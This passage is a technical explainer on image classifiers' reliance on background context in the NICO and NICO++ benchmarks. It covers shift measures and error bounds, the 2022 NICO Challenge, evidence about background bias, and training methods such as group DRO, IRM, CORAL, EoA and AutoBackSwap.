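"Sup" means the largest value that any pair can reach or approach. If the training and test photographs come from the same source, every pair disagrees equally often on both, so $M_{\text{cov}}$ is zero. If the two sets look completely different, some pair agrees on every training photograph and disagrees on every test photograph, so $M_{\text{cov}}$ is one.

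When the classifiers can be any functions at all, this is half the total difference between the two distributions of images:

$$M_{\text{cov}} = \frac{1}{2}\int \big|p_{\text{train}}(x) - p_{\text{test}}(x)\big|\,dx$$

Suppose 90% of the training photographs show snow and 10% show streets, the test set reverses these percentages, and nothing else changes. Then $M_{\text{cov}} = (0.8 + 0.8)/2 = 0.8$.

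For concept shift, let $f_{\text{train}}$ and $f_{\text{test}}$ be the labelling rules in the two sets. The measure is how often the two rules disagree. This can come out differently on the training photographs and on the test photographs, so there are two versions:

$$M_{\text{cpt}}^{\min} = \min\{L_{\text{train}}(f_{\text{train}}, f_{\text{test}}),\; L_{\text{test}}(f_{\text{train}}, f_{\text{test}})\}$$

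and $M_{\text{cpt}}^{\max}$, which takes the larger of the same two numbers. If huskies make up 5% of the training photographs and 10% of the test photographs, the values are 0.05 and 0.10.

These quantities limit the test error of any classifier $h$. Writing $\varepsilon$ for its error rate, the upper limit is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{test}}(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h) + M_{\text{cov}} + M_{\text{cpt}}^{\min}$$

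The proof bounds the test error, which is how often $h$ disagrees with the test labels on the test photographs. Replacing the test photographs with the training photographs changes this rate by at most $M_{\text{cov}}$. On the training photographs, $h$ can disagree with the test rule only where $h$ disagrees with the training rule or where the two rules disagree with each other. Adding these parts gives the limit. Starting from the test photographs instead gives the same result with the other value of the concept shift, so the smaller value applies.

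The same steps in the opposite direction give a lower limit:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{test}}(h) \ge M_{\text{cpt}}^{\max} - M_{\text{cov}} - \varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h)$$

If the labelling rules change a lot between training and testing but the photographs change little, a classifier that fits the training labels will get many test labels wrong. No training method can prevent this, because the training set contains no information about the new rule. Zhang's group conclude that a good benchmark needs a large covariate shift to make the task difficult and a small concept shift to keep it solvable.

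Their estimates for NICO++ and some other datasets are below. PACS and DomainNet mix photographs with drawings and other styles, and iWildCam consists of camera-trap pictures.

| Dataset | Covariate shift | Concept shift (larger value) |
|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | 0.338 | 0.192 |
| NICO | 0.276 | 0.298 |
| PACS | 0.325 | 0.537 |
| DomainNet | 0.302 | 0.612 |
| iWildCam | 0.134 | 0.569 |

NICO++ has the highest covariate shift in the table, but its lead over PACS is smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. The difference in concept shift is much clearer.

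For a classifier that makes no mistakes in training, the upper limit on test error for NICO++ is 0.338 + 0.152, or 49%, where 0.152 is the smaller value of the concept shift. Plain training has an error of about 23% in the official splits, so the limit holds but is loose. The lower limit is 0.192 − 0.338, which is negative and so rules out no error rate. For PACS, the lower limit is 0.212, which would mean that any classifier that fits the training set gets at least 21% of the test pictures wrong.

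That conclusion is doubtful because of how Zhang and colleagues estimated the concept shift. They couldn't ask people to relabel everything, so they trained one network on the training contexts and another on the test contexts, tried each on both sets, and used the networks in place of the two labelling rules. If the network trained on winter photographs mistakes a swimming dog for a seal, the mistake counts as concept shift, although people would call the animal a dog in either season. People would also call a sketch of a dog a dog, so the high value for PACS probably reflects how badly networks trained on photographs recognize drawings. The two inequalities are correct, but the estimates in the table differ somewhat from the quantities in the inequalities.

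The estimate of covariate shift also depends on networks, and it looks too low. For two-class classifiers, the paper relates this measure to how accurately a classifier can tell training photographs from test photographs:

$$M_{\text{cov}} = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

By that formula, 0.338 corresponds to an accuracy of 67%. Most people could surely do better at telling winter photographs from underwater ones, for example. Like NI, these measures are useful for comparing datasets under the same procedure, but they depend on the procedure as well as the photographs.

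The researchers argue that a low concept shift also makes test scores steadier. With plain training, changing the random starting point gave a standard deviation of 0.10 points on NICO++ and 0.82 on PACS. Steadier scores are useful because people gain less by picking the run with the best test score. But NICO++ is also about 23 times larger than PACS, and a bigger test set makes accuracy steadier by itself.

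### When each class has different contexts

The official splits leave the same contexts out of training for every class, so no context is deliberately linked to a particular class, unlike snow in the winter classifier example. NICO++ also has flexible settings, in which the contexts differ by class.

In the random setting, each class gets two dominant contexts from the shared ten, twelve minor contexts, and six test contexts. The training set includes every photograph from the dominant contexts and 50 from each minor one. If the dominant contexts for dogs are winter and water, the training set has 1,717 dogs in those two contexts and 600 in the other twelve, so 74% of the training dogs are in winter or water. If winter is one of the test contexts for cats, a classifier that has learned to associate winter with dogs will do worse on the cats in winter.

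The compositional setting removes this problem. Four contexts appear only in training, and every class takes its two dominant contexts from those four. If winter is one of them, winter may be linked to dogs in training, but the test set has no winter photographs, so the link can't mislead the classifier there.

Zhang and colleagues report these accuracies for ResNet-50:

| Setting | Plain training | Oracle | Gap |
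|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.19% | 84.60% | 10.4 |
| Compositional | 78.01% | 86.18% | 8.2 |

The gap is about two points larger when dominant contexts can mislead the network, and the difference is similar for ResNet-18, at 1.6 points. Context bias would produce this difference, but the network also trains on different photographs in the two settings.

Two points is a small difference compared with the results on Waterbirds or Spawrious, but the link between context and class is also much weaker in NICO++. With 80 classes and two dominant contexts for each, a shared context is dominant for 16 classes on average. A network that recognizes winter in a photograph still has to look at the object to choose among perhaps 16 likely classes. In Waterbirds, the background alone identifies the right class 95% of the time.

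### The 2022 NICO Challenge

Most of the scores above come from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which may include contexts missing from the NICO++ training set.

Pretraining raises accuracy substantially. In the first of the early splits, a ResNet-50 that Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch reached 57.88% on winter images and 50.54% on outdoor images, compared with 79.96% and 73.30% after pretraining. Leaked contexts can't explain the whole difference, since pretraining also provides over a million more photographs to learn about fur, wheels and leaves from. We can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributes.

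The NICO Challenge, a competition held with a computer vision conference in 2022, therefore banned pretrained networks. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) explain in *NICO Challenge* that they wanted to keep knowledge of the test contexts from leaking into the models, and to reward new ideas instead of extra training data. To enforce the rule, they themselves retrained the top ten teams' models and tested them on photographs the teams had never had access to.

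The competition had two tracks. In the common context track, all classes shared the same contexts, and the training photographs came with context labels. In the hybrid context track, contexts differed from class to class, and the teams got no context labels, as the competition entry *SimpleDG* (2022) describes. The hybrid track is closer to an ordinary photo collection, which has no labels for contexts such as snow.

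Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Bag of Tricks for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe the entry that won the common context track. They had 88,866 training photographs of 60 classes. Starting from a standard network, they added one change after another and measured accuracy on the public test set of 13,907 photographs:

| Change, in the order they added it | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting network | 56.61% |
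| Varying the image size during training | 64.33% |
| Blending pairs of training photographs | 76.52% |
| Random distortions of the training photographs | 78.92% |
| Combining the answers for several versions of each test photograph | 80.53% |
| Also predicting whether the object is a plant, animal, vehicle or other object | 81.53% |
| Larger images | 84.08% |
| Longer training | 86.87% |
| Combining three networks | 88.16% |

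Blending photographs helped most. One form pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area, so if part of a dog photograph covers 30% of a cat photograph, the label becomes 30% dog and 70% cat. The other form lays one picture over another, like a double exposure. In both forms, the network trains on dogs combined with pieces of other photographs' backgrounds, which may weaken the link between a class and its surroundings.

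Blending also makes it harder for a network to memorise its training set, which would help even if the contexts stayed the same. So would larger images, longer training and combining several networks. Chen's team give no score for familiar contexts, so it isn't clear whether they reduced context bias or just built a better classifier. The extra task of predicting "plant" or "animal" was a response to strange mistakes, such as labelling a bicycle as a horse and wheat as a monkey.

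The winning entry did not use the context labels. When the team trained a network to predict the context as well as the class, accuracy fell, perhaps because the extra task made the network focus more on the surroundings. Three methods designed for domain generalization also lowered the score, by 1.0 to 2.4 points.

The winning entry came first on both tests, but its accuracy on the private set of 35,920 photographs was 75.65%, 12.5 points lower than on the public set. Chen and colleagues had used the public set to decide which changes to keep, so the public score is probably somewhat too high. But that set has almost 14,000 photographs, so choosing changes this way is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The private photographs were probably harder for the network.

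## Does a drop on NICO prove that the background is to blame?

A drop in accuracy on new contexts does not by itself prove that a classifier relied on the background. Suppose a network trains on dogs on snow and grass and gets 90% of such dogs right, but only 70% of dogs in water. To attribute the drop to the background, we have to show that the water photographs aren't simply harder, and that the background made the difference rather than the dogs. Even then, the network may have made more errors because water was new to it, rather than because it had used snow and grass as evidence for "dog".

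### What the oracle rules out

Comparing scores from different NICO settings can't even show that the shift lowered accuracy. *Treatment Learning Causal Transformer for Noisy Image Classification* (2022) reports these results for CNBB, the balancing method that came with NICO, and for the paper's own method:

| Setting | CNBB | The paper's method |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum bias | 42.96% | 57.02% |
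| Proportional bias | 44.15% | 58.75% |
| Compositional bias | 45.16% | 60.98% |

Accuracy rises as the settings get nominally harder. A bigger shift is unlikely to improve accuracy. More likely, the settings use different photographs, and those differences affect accuracy more than the shift does.

The oracle in NICO++, which trains on other photographs from the test contexts, solves much of this problem. If it gets most of the water photographs right, they can't be too blurred or badly labelled to classify.

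However, the oracle learns what dogs look like in water as well as what water looks like. Consider a network that ignores backgrounds completely and has trained only on dogs that are fully visible. It gets 90% of such dogs right, but only 40% when just the head is above water. If two in five water dogs show only the head, its accuracy in water is

$$0.6 \times 90\% + 0.4 \times 40\% = 70\%$$

An oracle that has trained on swimming dogs might get 80% of the heads right, which brings its accuracy to 86%. The gap between the two networks is 16 points, although neither used the background. These numbers are invented, but the real scores for water in the official NICO++ splits are similar, at 71.0% for plain training and 86.2% for the oracle. The real gap could therefore occur without any context bias.

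Part of the gap may also come from the oracle's own reliance on context, since it can learn which classes are common in water photographs.

### The dog changes along with the background

Other contexts besides water also change how a dog looks. Dim light hides the colour and texture of its coat. A dog on a beach may be a small figure in the distance, while a dog at home may be curled up close to the camera. NICO has no pairs of photographs that show the same dog in the same pose on different backgrounds, so no comparison within the dataset changes only the background. CounterAnimal, a later collection of animal photographs, has led to a similar dispute.

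Zhang and colleagues nevertheless attribute the shift in NICO++ to backgrounds. Its covariate shift is about as large as in datasets that include drawings, so they conclude that backgrounds can change images as much as style can. But they measured the shift on whole photographs, so their measurement also includes changes in light, pose and size.

Two recent experiments altered the images. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) treated each picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that span the whole picture to fine ones a few pixels wide. They removed some of the broadest patterns from the training and test photographs in NICO++. This raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on four contexts and tested on a fifth, by 8% in one case and 4% in another. Seven other combinations of contexts gave similar results.

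Şirin and colleagues conclude that the network had relied on background cues. That is plausible, since a snowfield is mostly one broad pale patch. But the broad patterns also include the photograph's overall brightness and the main colour of the dog's coat, so removing them makes a dim photograph more like a daylight one whatever the background. Removing them also raised accuracy by up to 10% on other kinds of images, such as fabrics and tissue samples, when the training and test images came from the same source, so accuracy can improve without a change of context.

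The other experiment replaced parts of the training photographs. In *Rank2Replace*, Feng, Liao and Lin (2026) divided each photograph into seven regions and had a model that handles both images and text rank them by relevance to the task. During training, they kept the features of the top region and replaced those of the other six with features from another random photograph, without changing the label. A dog's head might appear with the surroundings of a bus. Accuracy rose from 64.1% to 72.5% on autumn and rock photographs, neither of which the network had trained on, and from 62.8% to 71.7% on dim and grass photographs.

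This is better evidence that surroundings matter, because the swaps break any link between the surroundings and the class. But a region can be part of the animal. If the top region is the head, the swaps remove the dog's legs and body too, so the network learns to recognize dogs from their heads. That would help with dogs in water or behind a rock, even if the network had never used the background. Some of the improvement may also come from the ranking itself, since the network received the regions in order of relevance. Across four datasets, ranking without swaps raised average accuracy by about four points, and adding the swaps raised it by roughly the same amount again.

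### Contexts that aren't backgrounds

Some of the original NICO's contexts describe the animal. For dogs, "eating", "lying" and "running" account for 508 of the 1,624 photographs, or 31%. If a researcher picks three of the ten dog contexts at random for the test set, the chance that at least one of them is an action is

$$1 - \frac{7 \times 6 \times 5}{10 \times 9 \times 8} = 71\%$$

A drop on such a test may come from an unfamiliar posture instead of the background.

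Schlinge and colleagues ran into this problem in 2025 while studying prototype networks, which classify a photograph by comparing its parts with typical parts learned in training, called prototypes. Because researchers can display the matching parts, these networks should be easier to check for reliance on the background. The team wanted training and test sets with different backgrounds, to see whether the prototypes would still match parts of the animals. They found too few distinct environments among NICO's context labels, so they divided the 12,980 animal photographs by hue, saturation and brightness instead.

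They tested three kinds of prototype network, each built on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet:

| Network | Accuracy on NICO animals |
|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 90.0% |
| ProtoPNet, after removing prototypes that seemed to represent background | 90.2% |
| ProtoPool | 89.9% |
| PIPNet | 91.4% |

These high scores don't show that the networks ignored the background. ImageNet contains many of the same animals, and there is no score for a random split, so we can't tell whether dividing by colour made the task harder. Colour is also an imperfect substitute for background. NICO has no outlines of the animals, so a split by colour probably also separates pale dogs from dark ones and sunny days from dull ones.

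In the examples the researchers showed, PIPNet's prototypes fell on the background more often in NICO than in the collections of birds and cars, while ProtoPool's fell on it less often. Yet PIPNet had the highest accuracy. This is weak evidence, because the researchers measured overlap with the background only for the birds. NICO has no outlines of the objects, so they could judge it only by looking at examples. Still, it illustrates that a network can score well on a shifted test while using the background.

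Removing background prototypes made almost no difference to accuracy on NICO, but this result is similarly hard to interpret. Schlinge and colleagues found that the procedure didn't consistently remove the prototypes it targeted, so the background may still have mattered.

NICO++ mostly avoids the problem with actions, because none of its shared contexts is one.

### Does NICO link contexts to classes?

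Lynch and colleagues object that NICO doesn't create explicit spurious correlations between contexts and classes. In Spawrious, their own benchmark, the link between breed and background reverses in the test. They state the condition for a one-to-one link as

$$\text{corr}_{\text{train}}(\text{context}, \text{class}) > 0, \qquad \text{corr}_{\text{test}}(\text{context}, \text{class}) < 0$$

Here the correlation is between two yes-or-no facts, such as "the background is jungle" and "the dog is a bulldog".

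Whether NICO meets this condition depends on how researchers split it. In its proportional setting, they can give each animal its own dominant context in training, as Wang and colleagues tried to do, and a different one in the test. In the adversarial setting of He and colleagues, the training images of animals in streets may show only cats, elephants and horses, while the test includes dogs in streets.

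The animal and vehicle split by Ye and colleagues meets the condition most clearly, because the test set reverses the pairings of context and class seen in training. With snow and beach counted as one context and forest and grass as another, the correlation between context and class is +0.93 in training and −0.80 in testing. So the objection is wrong about what NICO can do.

The random setting of NICO++ also links contexts to classes, but only weakly, because about 16 classes share each dominant context.

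The objection does hold for the official NICO++ splits, which leave the same contexts out of training for every class. The network can lose a cue that helped in training, but the correlation isn't reversed. A low score on these splits therefore shows poor performance in an unfamiliar context, which is a broader problem than reliance on a spurious correlation.

A reversed link makes the wrong answers more informative, but it doesn't fix the problem of changing animals, since an animal on snow still differs from one in a forest in more than its background. If a network labels street dogs "elephant" or "horse" much more often than "bear", and elephants and horses were common in the training streets, the street is a likely reason for the errors. If it mostly picks animals with a similar build, the dog's appearance is a better explanation. Anyone with a trained network and NICO's labels can check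 this.

### New contexts and changed links

The distinction that Ye and colleagues draw between diversity shift (new contexts) and correlation shift (changed links to the class) makes this difference more precise. They define diversity shift through the contexts $z$ that occur in only one of the two sets:

$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{z:\; p(z)\,q(z)=0} \big|p(z) - q(z)\big|$$

where $p(z)$ and $q(z)$ are the shares of context $z$ in the training and test sets. Suppose training uses seven equally common dog contexts. If the test contains all ten in equal numbers, the three new ones have a combined share of 0.3, so the diversity shift is 0.15. If the test contains only the three new ones, it is 1, the maximum.

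For real photographs, the researchers estimated both shifts from the features of a network that they trained to tell the training set from the test set. Some of their estimates are:

| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| Camera-trap animals at four places | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| NICO | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| CelebA (hair colour linked to gender) | 0.02 | 0.29 |
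| Coloured digits | 0.00 | 0.55 |

NICO's position in the table comes from the split of animals and vehicles described above, not from the photographs. If the researchers had tested only on contexts missing from training, a count of the context labels would have given a diversity shift of 1 and a correlation shift of 0. Calling NICO a "correlation shift dataset" without naming the split is therefore misleading.

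The distinction affects which training methods seem to work. On this NICO split, only one of 15 corrective methods beat plain training by more than the margin of error (74.3% against 72.1%). That same method did worse than plain training on CelebA and the coloured digits, even though correlation shift dominates those datasets too.

Researchers still use the two categories. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a study of additive models, attributes correlation shift to a hidden variable that affects both the label and other features. In a photo collection, that variable could be the season, because winter covers the ground in snow and may also change which pets people photograph.

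A drop under correlation shift is the better evidence of context bias, because every context also occurs in training, which makes unfamiliarity a less likely cause. It doesn't prove context bias, since a context can cause errors just by being rare, as snow is for the training animals in this NICO split.

### What counts as "out of context"?

The score also depends on which photographs a researcher counts as unusual. Madras and Zemel describe such tests as using extra information about each photograph, such as the background or the camera's location, to write a rule that selects the test photographs. The rule for Waterbirds is that the background doesn't match the bird, and the rule for camera traps is that the camera wasn't in the training set. NICO's context labels allow both kinds of rule.

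They then applied two rules to the same collection of everyday photographs. People had captioned these photographs and outlined the objects and surfaces in them. A classifier had to decide whether a photograph contained a certain object.

Their co-occurrence rule looks for things that usually accompany the object and take up more of the picture than it does. For an object $Y$ and a possible cue $C$, it calculates

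$$A(C, Y) = \text{average of } \big[\text{area}(C) - \text{area}(Y)\big] \text{ over training pictures with } Y$$

and counts $C$ as a cue if the result is above 0.05, or 5% of the picture. Grass is such a cue for cows. A picture of a cow is out of context if all the cows' usual cues are missing or small.

For the gist rule, a language model turns each picture's five captions into lists of numbers. If their average is very different from the average for training pictures that contain the object, the scene counts as unusual.

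The rules can disagree about the same picture. Cows standing on pavement are out of context by the co-occurrence rule, because there is no grass, but not by the gist rule, because the captions are about cows. If a picture shows a giraffe in front of a grassy field with some cows far behind it, the cows are out of context by the gist rule but not by the co-occurrence rule.

Madras and Zemel compared plain training with group DRO, which focuses training on the group with the highest loss. The scores below are for out-of-context pictures, and the first two rows average over 12 objects. A score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random picture with the object above a random picture without it. For Waterbirds, it is the probability that the classifier ranks a random picture of one kind of bird above one of the other kind. Guessing would score 0.5 in either case.

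| Test | Plain training | Group DRO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence rule | 0.865 | 0.911 | 0.046 |
| Gist rule | 0.826 | 0.849 | 0.023 |
| Waterbirds | 0.691 | 0.929 | 0.238 |

The gain on Waterbirds is ten times the gain under the gist rule. For some objects, the choice of rule changes which method scores higher. For fire hydrants, group DRO raised the score from 0.913 to 0.946 under the co-occurrence rule but lowered it from 0.840 to 0.823 under the gist rule.

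Group DRO requires group labels during training, and the researchers defined the groups by the object and its strongest co-occurring cue. Unsurprisingly, the method helps most when the test uses nearly the same definition. The same could happen on NICO. A method that uses the label "on snow" may do well on a test based on that label but still fail when the unusual part of the scene has no label.

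### Duplicate photographs

Because the photographs in NICO++ come from several search engines and thousands of search phrases, some appear more than once. Feng and colleagues removed exact copies from the public part of the dataset, which reduced it from 88,866 photographs to 86,718. They kept one copy of each photograph if all its copies had the same class and context labels, and discarded every copy if the labels differed.

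A photograph with two context labels can end up in both the training and test sets. If one copy of a dog picture is labeled "autumn" and the other "grass", a network that trains on grass and is tested on autumn will be tested on a picture it trained on. This makes the drop look smaller than it is. Copies with the same context label make the drop look larger, because they can help only the oracle, which trains and tests on the same contexts.

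Exact copies can't explain the large gaps, though. Removing 2,148 files means that at most 4,296 photographs, or 4.8% of the total, had a copy. The oracle already gets 86% to 91% of the test photographs right in the official splits, so if the copies were spread evenly, getting every one right would raise its accuracy by less than one point. The gaps are 8 to 17 points. Feng and colleagues did not merge cropped or recompressed copies, so the total number of duplicates is probably higher.

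### Swapping the background

The best way to find the cause of a particular drop is to swap the backgrounds of the test photographs themselves. NICO has no outlines, so this requires a program that cuts out the animals and some checking by hand. For a network that does worse on dogs in streets than on dogs on snow, a researcher could cut out both sets of dogs and paste each dog onto the background of a different photograph. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

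| | Pasted onto snow | Pasted onto a street |
|---|---|---|
| **Dogs from snow photographs** | 90% | 84% |
| **Dogs from street photographs** | 76% | 70% |

Every picture has been cut and pasted, so rough edges are less likely to explain the differences in accuracy. Accuracy falls by 20 points from the top left to the bottom right. Changing only the background lowers it by 6 points, and changing only the dogs lowers it by 14. The background would then be a real but minor cause, and most of the drop would come from how the street dogs look. In practice, the background may matter more for one set of dogs than for the other, so the researcher should report all four numbers.

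Streets might still confuse the network only because they are unfamiliar. To test that, the researcher can use two backgrounds that were equally common in training, such as snow that mostly appeared with dogs and living rooms that mostly appeared with cats. If the network relies on the link between background and class, it should misclassify pasted dogs more often in living rooms and pasted cats more often on snow. If it misclassifies both animals more often in living rooms, the rooms are probably just harder backgrounds.

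## Which training methods reduce the failure?

Several training methods make classifiers less dependent on context, but how much they help varies a lot between benchmarks. On Waterbirds, the best ones remove nearly all of the failure. On the official NICO++ splits, the best of the 19 methods that Zhang and colleagues compared with plain training recovers about 15% of the accuracy that the shift costs. That percentage is the share of the gap between plain training and the oracle that a method closes:

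$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{plain training}}{\text{oracle} - \text{plain training}}$$

If plain training gets 70% of the photographs right, the oracle gets 90% and a new method gets 75%, the method has closed a quarter of the gap. Even a method that removed all context bias would probably not close the whole gap, because part of it comes from animals that look different in new contexts, such as swimming dogs.

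Some methods use only the class labels. Others also need the context of each training photograph, or the animal's location in it.

### Reweighting photographs without context labels

CNBB, the method that He and colleagues published with NICO, gives every photograph in a training batch a weight. It chooses the weights so that the network's features stop occurring together. Suppose a batch contains these ten photographs:

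| | On snow | In a street |
|---|---|---|
| **Dogs** | 4 | 1 |
| **Cats** | 1 | 4 |

Suppose also that the network has one feature for snow and another for a dog's long muzzle. The muzzle appears in 80% of the snow photographs and 20% of the street photographs. If the two unusual photographs count four times as much as the others, the muzzle's weighted share becomes 50% in both places. Snow then gives no information about the muzzle, so the network gains nothing by using snow to predict "dog".

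CNBB looks for such weights without knowing which feature represents snow. It first pushes each feature towards −1 or +1, so that the feature is roughly either off or on. It then takes each feature in turn and compares the photographs where it is on with those where it is off. If the other features have different averages in these two sets, CNBB adjusts the weights to shrink the difference:

$$\min_W \sum_{j} \left\lVert \frac{\sum_i W_i I_{ij}\, g_{-j}(x_i)}{\sum_i W_i I_{ij}} - \frac{\sum_i W_i (1-I_{ij})\, g_{-j}(x_i)}{\sum_i W_i (1-I_{ij})} \right\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert W \rVert_2^2$$

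Here $W_i$ is the weight of photograph $i$, $I_{ij}$ is 1 if feature $j$ is on in that photograph and 0 if not, and $g_{-j}$ is all the features except $j$. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. The last term keeps a few photographs from getting most of the weight. If $\alpha$ is very large, the weights are nearly equal and CNBB is close to ordinary training. The network then takes one training step in which each photograph's loss counts in proportion to its weight, and the procedure repeats with the next batch.

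The idea comes from research on cause and effect, where statisticians reweight patients so that those who received a treatment resemble those who didn't.

Balancing improved accuracy only slightly on NICO. With a random split of the animals, accuracy rose from 49.60% to 49.94%. In the three experiments with a deliberate shift, the average gain over the same network without balancing was 1.2 to 1.5 points. For vehicles in three unseen contexts, for example, accuracy rose from 37.07% to 38.98% when the training contexts were equally common. This closed about 7% of the gap to the 63.0% that plain training reached on a random split, though that figure is only a rough substitute for an oracle's accuracy.

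The gain was larger when the shift was larger, as one would expect if CNBB reduces context bias. But He and colleagues tried nine values of $\alpha$ in every experiment, and they describe only training and test photographs, with no third set for choosing among them. Some of this small gain could come from picking the best value.

CNBB also has two limitations that better tuning can't fix. If a batch has no cats on snow and no dogs in streets, no set of weights can separate snow from muzzles. Because CNBB can't distinguish spurious links from real ones, it penalizes links between features that belong together, such as a dog's muzzle and its ears.

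StableNet, a successor to CNBB, also weights the photographs to make features independent of each other. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, it closed 8% of the gap on the official NICO++ splits. In the flexible settings, where contexts differ by class, it closed 31% of the gap when the dominant contexts could mislead the network (77.37%, against 74.19% for plain training and 84.60% for the oracle), but only 2% when they couldn't. This difference suggests that StableNet weakens misleading links, as its designers intended, but does much less about contexts that are merely new.

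### Using the context labels

If every training photograph has a context label, training can aim directly at the worst group. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, replaces the average loss with the highest loss in any group:

$$\min_f \max_g L_g(f)$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$, such as dogs in streets. Switching abruptly from one group to another would make training unstable, so in practice each group has a weight $q_g$ that changes gradually:

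$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}\, e^{\eta L_{g'}}}$$

Suppose four groups start with equal weights, and their losses are 0.1 for snow dogs, 0.1 for street cats, 0.5 for snow cats and 1.2 for street dogs. With $\eta = 1$, the street dogs' weight rises from 25% to 46% after one step, and the snow dogs' weight falls to 15%. Researchers typically use a much smaller $\eta$, so the weights move more slowly. Training then focuses on the street dogs until another group has a higher loss. The method stops working if the network memorises the few street dogs in the training set, because their loss is then close to zero too.

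Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a classifier that is the best possible one in every training context at once. Its usual form is

$$\min_f \sum_e \left( L_e(f) + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_w L_e(w \cdot f)\big|_{w=1} \right\rVert^2 \right)$$

where $e$ is a training context, or a set of photographs from one source, and $w$ is a number that multiplies all the classifier's scores. The second term is a penalty. It is zero if making the scores slightly larger or smaller would not lower the loss in that context.

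For example, suppose the usual background matches the animal in 90% of the photographs in one training set and 70% in another. A classifier that uses only the background should give that background log-odds of 2.20 in the first set and 0.85 in the second. No single value suits both sets, so the classifier receives a penalty. A classifier that uses only the animal's shape receives no penalty if the shape is equally reliable in both sets.

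CORAL, short for correlation alignment, tries to make the features look the same in every context:

$$\min_f \; L(f) + \lambda \sum_{e < e'} \left( \lVert \mu_e - \mu_{e'} \rVert^2 + \lVert C_e - C_{e'} \rVert^2 \right)$$

Here $\mu_e$ is the average of the features in context $e$, and $C_e$ is their covariance, which describes how they vary together. A feature that responds to snow has a high average in snow photographs and a low one in street photographs, so the network can reduce the penalty by dropping it. But if dogs are more common in the snow photographs, a muzzle feature also has different averages in the two contexts, so CORAL penalizes it too.

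On the official NICO++ splits, CORAL closed 11% of the gap, group DRO 2% and IRM almost none. The results for group DRO and IRM aren't surprising, because both methods correct for differences between the training contexts, and these splits test on contexts that no class had in training. A network that does equally well on grass, in water, outdoors and in dim light may still do badly in autumn.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) uses group labels only in its final step. It trains a network in the ordinary way, freezes every layer except the last, and retrains that layer on a set with equal numbers of images from each group. Kirichenko and colleagues designed it for networks that already recognize the object but give the background too much influence. In tests by Roder and Schweighofer, DFR raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 90.7%, compared with 82.2% for group DRO.

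Errors in the context labels weaken these methods. Feng and colleagues added random errors to some labels and averaged worst-group accuracy over four datasets, including NICO++. IRM scored 61.3% with the correct labels, 54.3% with errors in 10% of them and 42.7% with errors in half. NICO's context labels overlap, so methods that train on them already use imperfect information.

### Averaging the network's weights

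A network's weights are the adjustable numbers inside it, not to be confused with the weights that CNBB gives to photographs. Training changes them a little at every step, and plain training normally keeps the values from a single step. SWAD keeps an average over many steps instead:

$$\bar{\theta} = \frac{1}{t_2 - t_1 + 1} \sum_{t=t_1}^{t_2} \theta_t$$

where $\theta_t$ is the full set of weights after step $t$. It starts averaging when the loss on held-out photographs stops falling and ends when that loss has clearly risen again. The aim is to find weights in a "flat" region, where small changes hardly affect the loss. The hope is that a network there will also cope better with small changes in the photographs.

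EoA, short for "ensemble of averages", trains several networks, averages each network's weights over its own training run, and combines the networks' predictions.

This table shows the share of the gap that each method closed in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. They didn't report scores for CORAL, group DRO or IRM in the flexible settings.

| Method | Official splits | Random setting | Compositional setting |
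|---|---|---|---|
| EoA | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| SWAD | 13% | 14% | −13% |
| CORAL | 11% | | |
| StableNet | 8% | 31% | 2% |
| Group DRO | 2% | | |
| IRM | 0% | | |

On the official splits, EoA reached 78.88%, compared with 77.08% for plain training and 88.99% for the oracle. It closed about 20% of the gap between plain training and the oracle in dim light and 11% in autumn.

EoA probably doesn't reduce context bias specifically. Nothing in the method distinguishes an animal from its background, and it helped equally in the random setting, where dominant contexts can mislead the network, and in the compositional setting, where they can't. Combining several networks usually improves accuracy on familiar contexts too, so an oracle built the same way would probably score above 88.99%, and EoA would close less than 15% of that larger gap.

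### Putting the animal on other backgrounds

Group DRO and DFR need some exceptions in the training set, such as a few dogs in streets. To see what happens without any, Roder and Schweighofer left out the 240 Waterbirds training pictures that break the usual pairing. They also tested AutoBackSwap, a method they published in June 2026, which makes its own exceptions. These are the worst-group accuracies:

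| Method | With exceptions in training | Without exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| CORAL | 78.4% | 22.0% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Earlier method with exact outlines of the birds | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% |

When the training data had no exceptions to the link between object and background, the methods that use group labels did worse than plain training. DFR retrains the last layer on a balanced set, but it can balance only the groups that exist. If every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, bird and background are still perfectly linked in the balanced set, so retraining can't remove the link.

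AutoBackSwap begins with a person labelling a few hundred training pictures. Each picture is divided into a grid of 16 by 16 squares, and the person marks the squares that contain part of the bird. For Waterbirds, one person labelled 287 pictures in a little over four hours. A small network trained on these labels then finds the birds in the rest of the training set.

Second, the program cuts every picture into bird and background. It uses a strict threshold for the bird, to avoid taking bits of water along with it, and a loose one for the background, to avoid leaving bits of bird behind. Third, an image generator fills the hole in the background. Fourth, during training, the program keeps pasting birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds, after slightly rotating, resizing and moving them:

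$$\tilde{x} = m \odot x_i + (1 - m) \odot b_j$$

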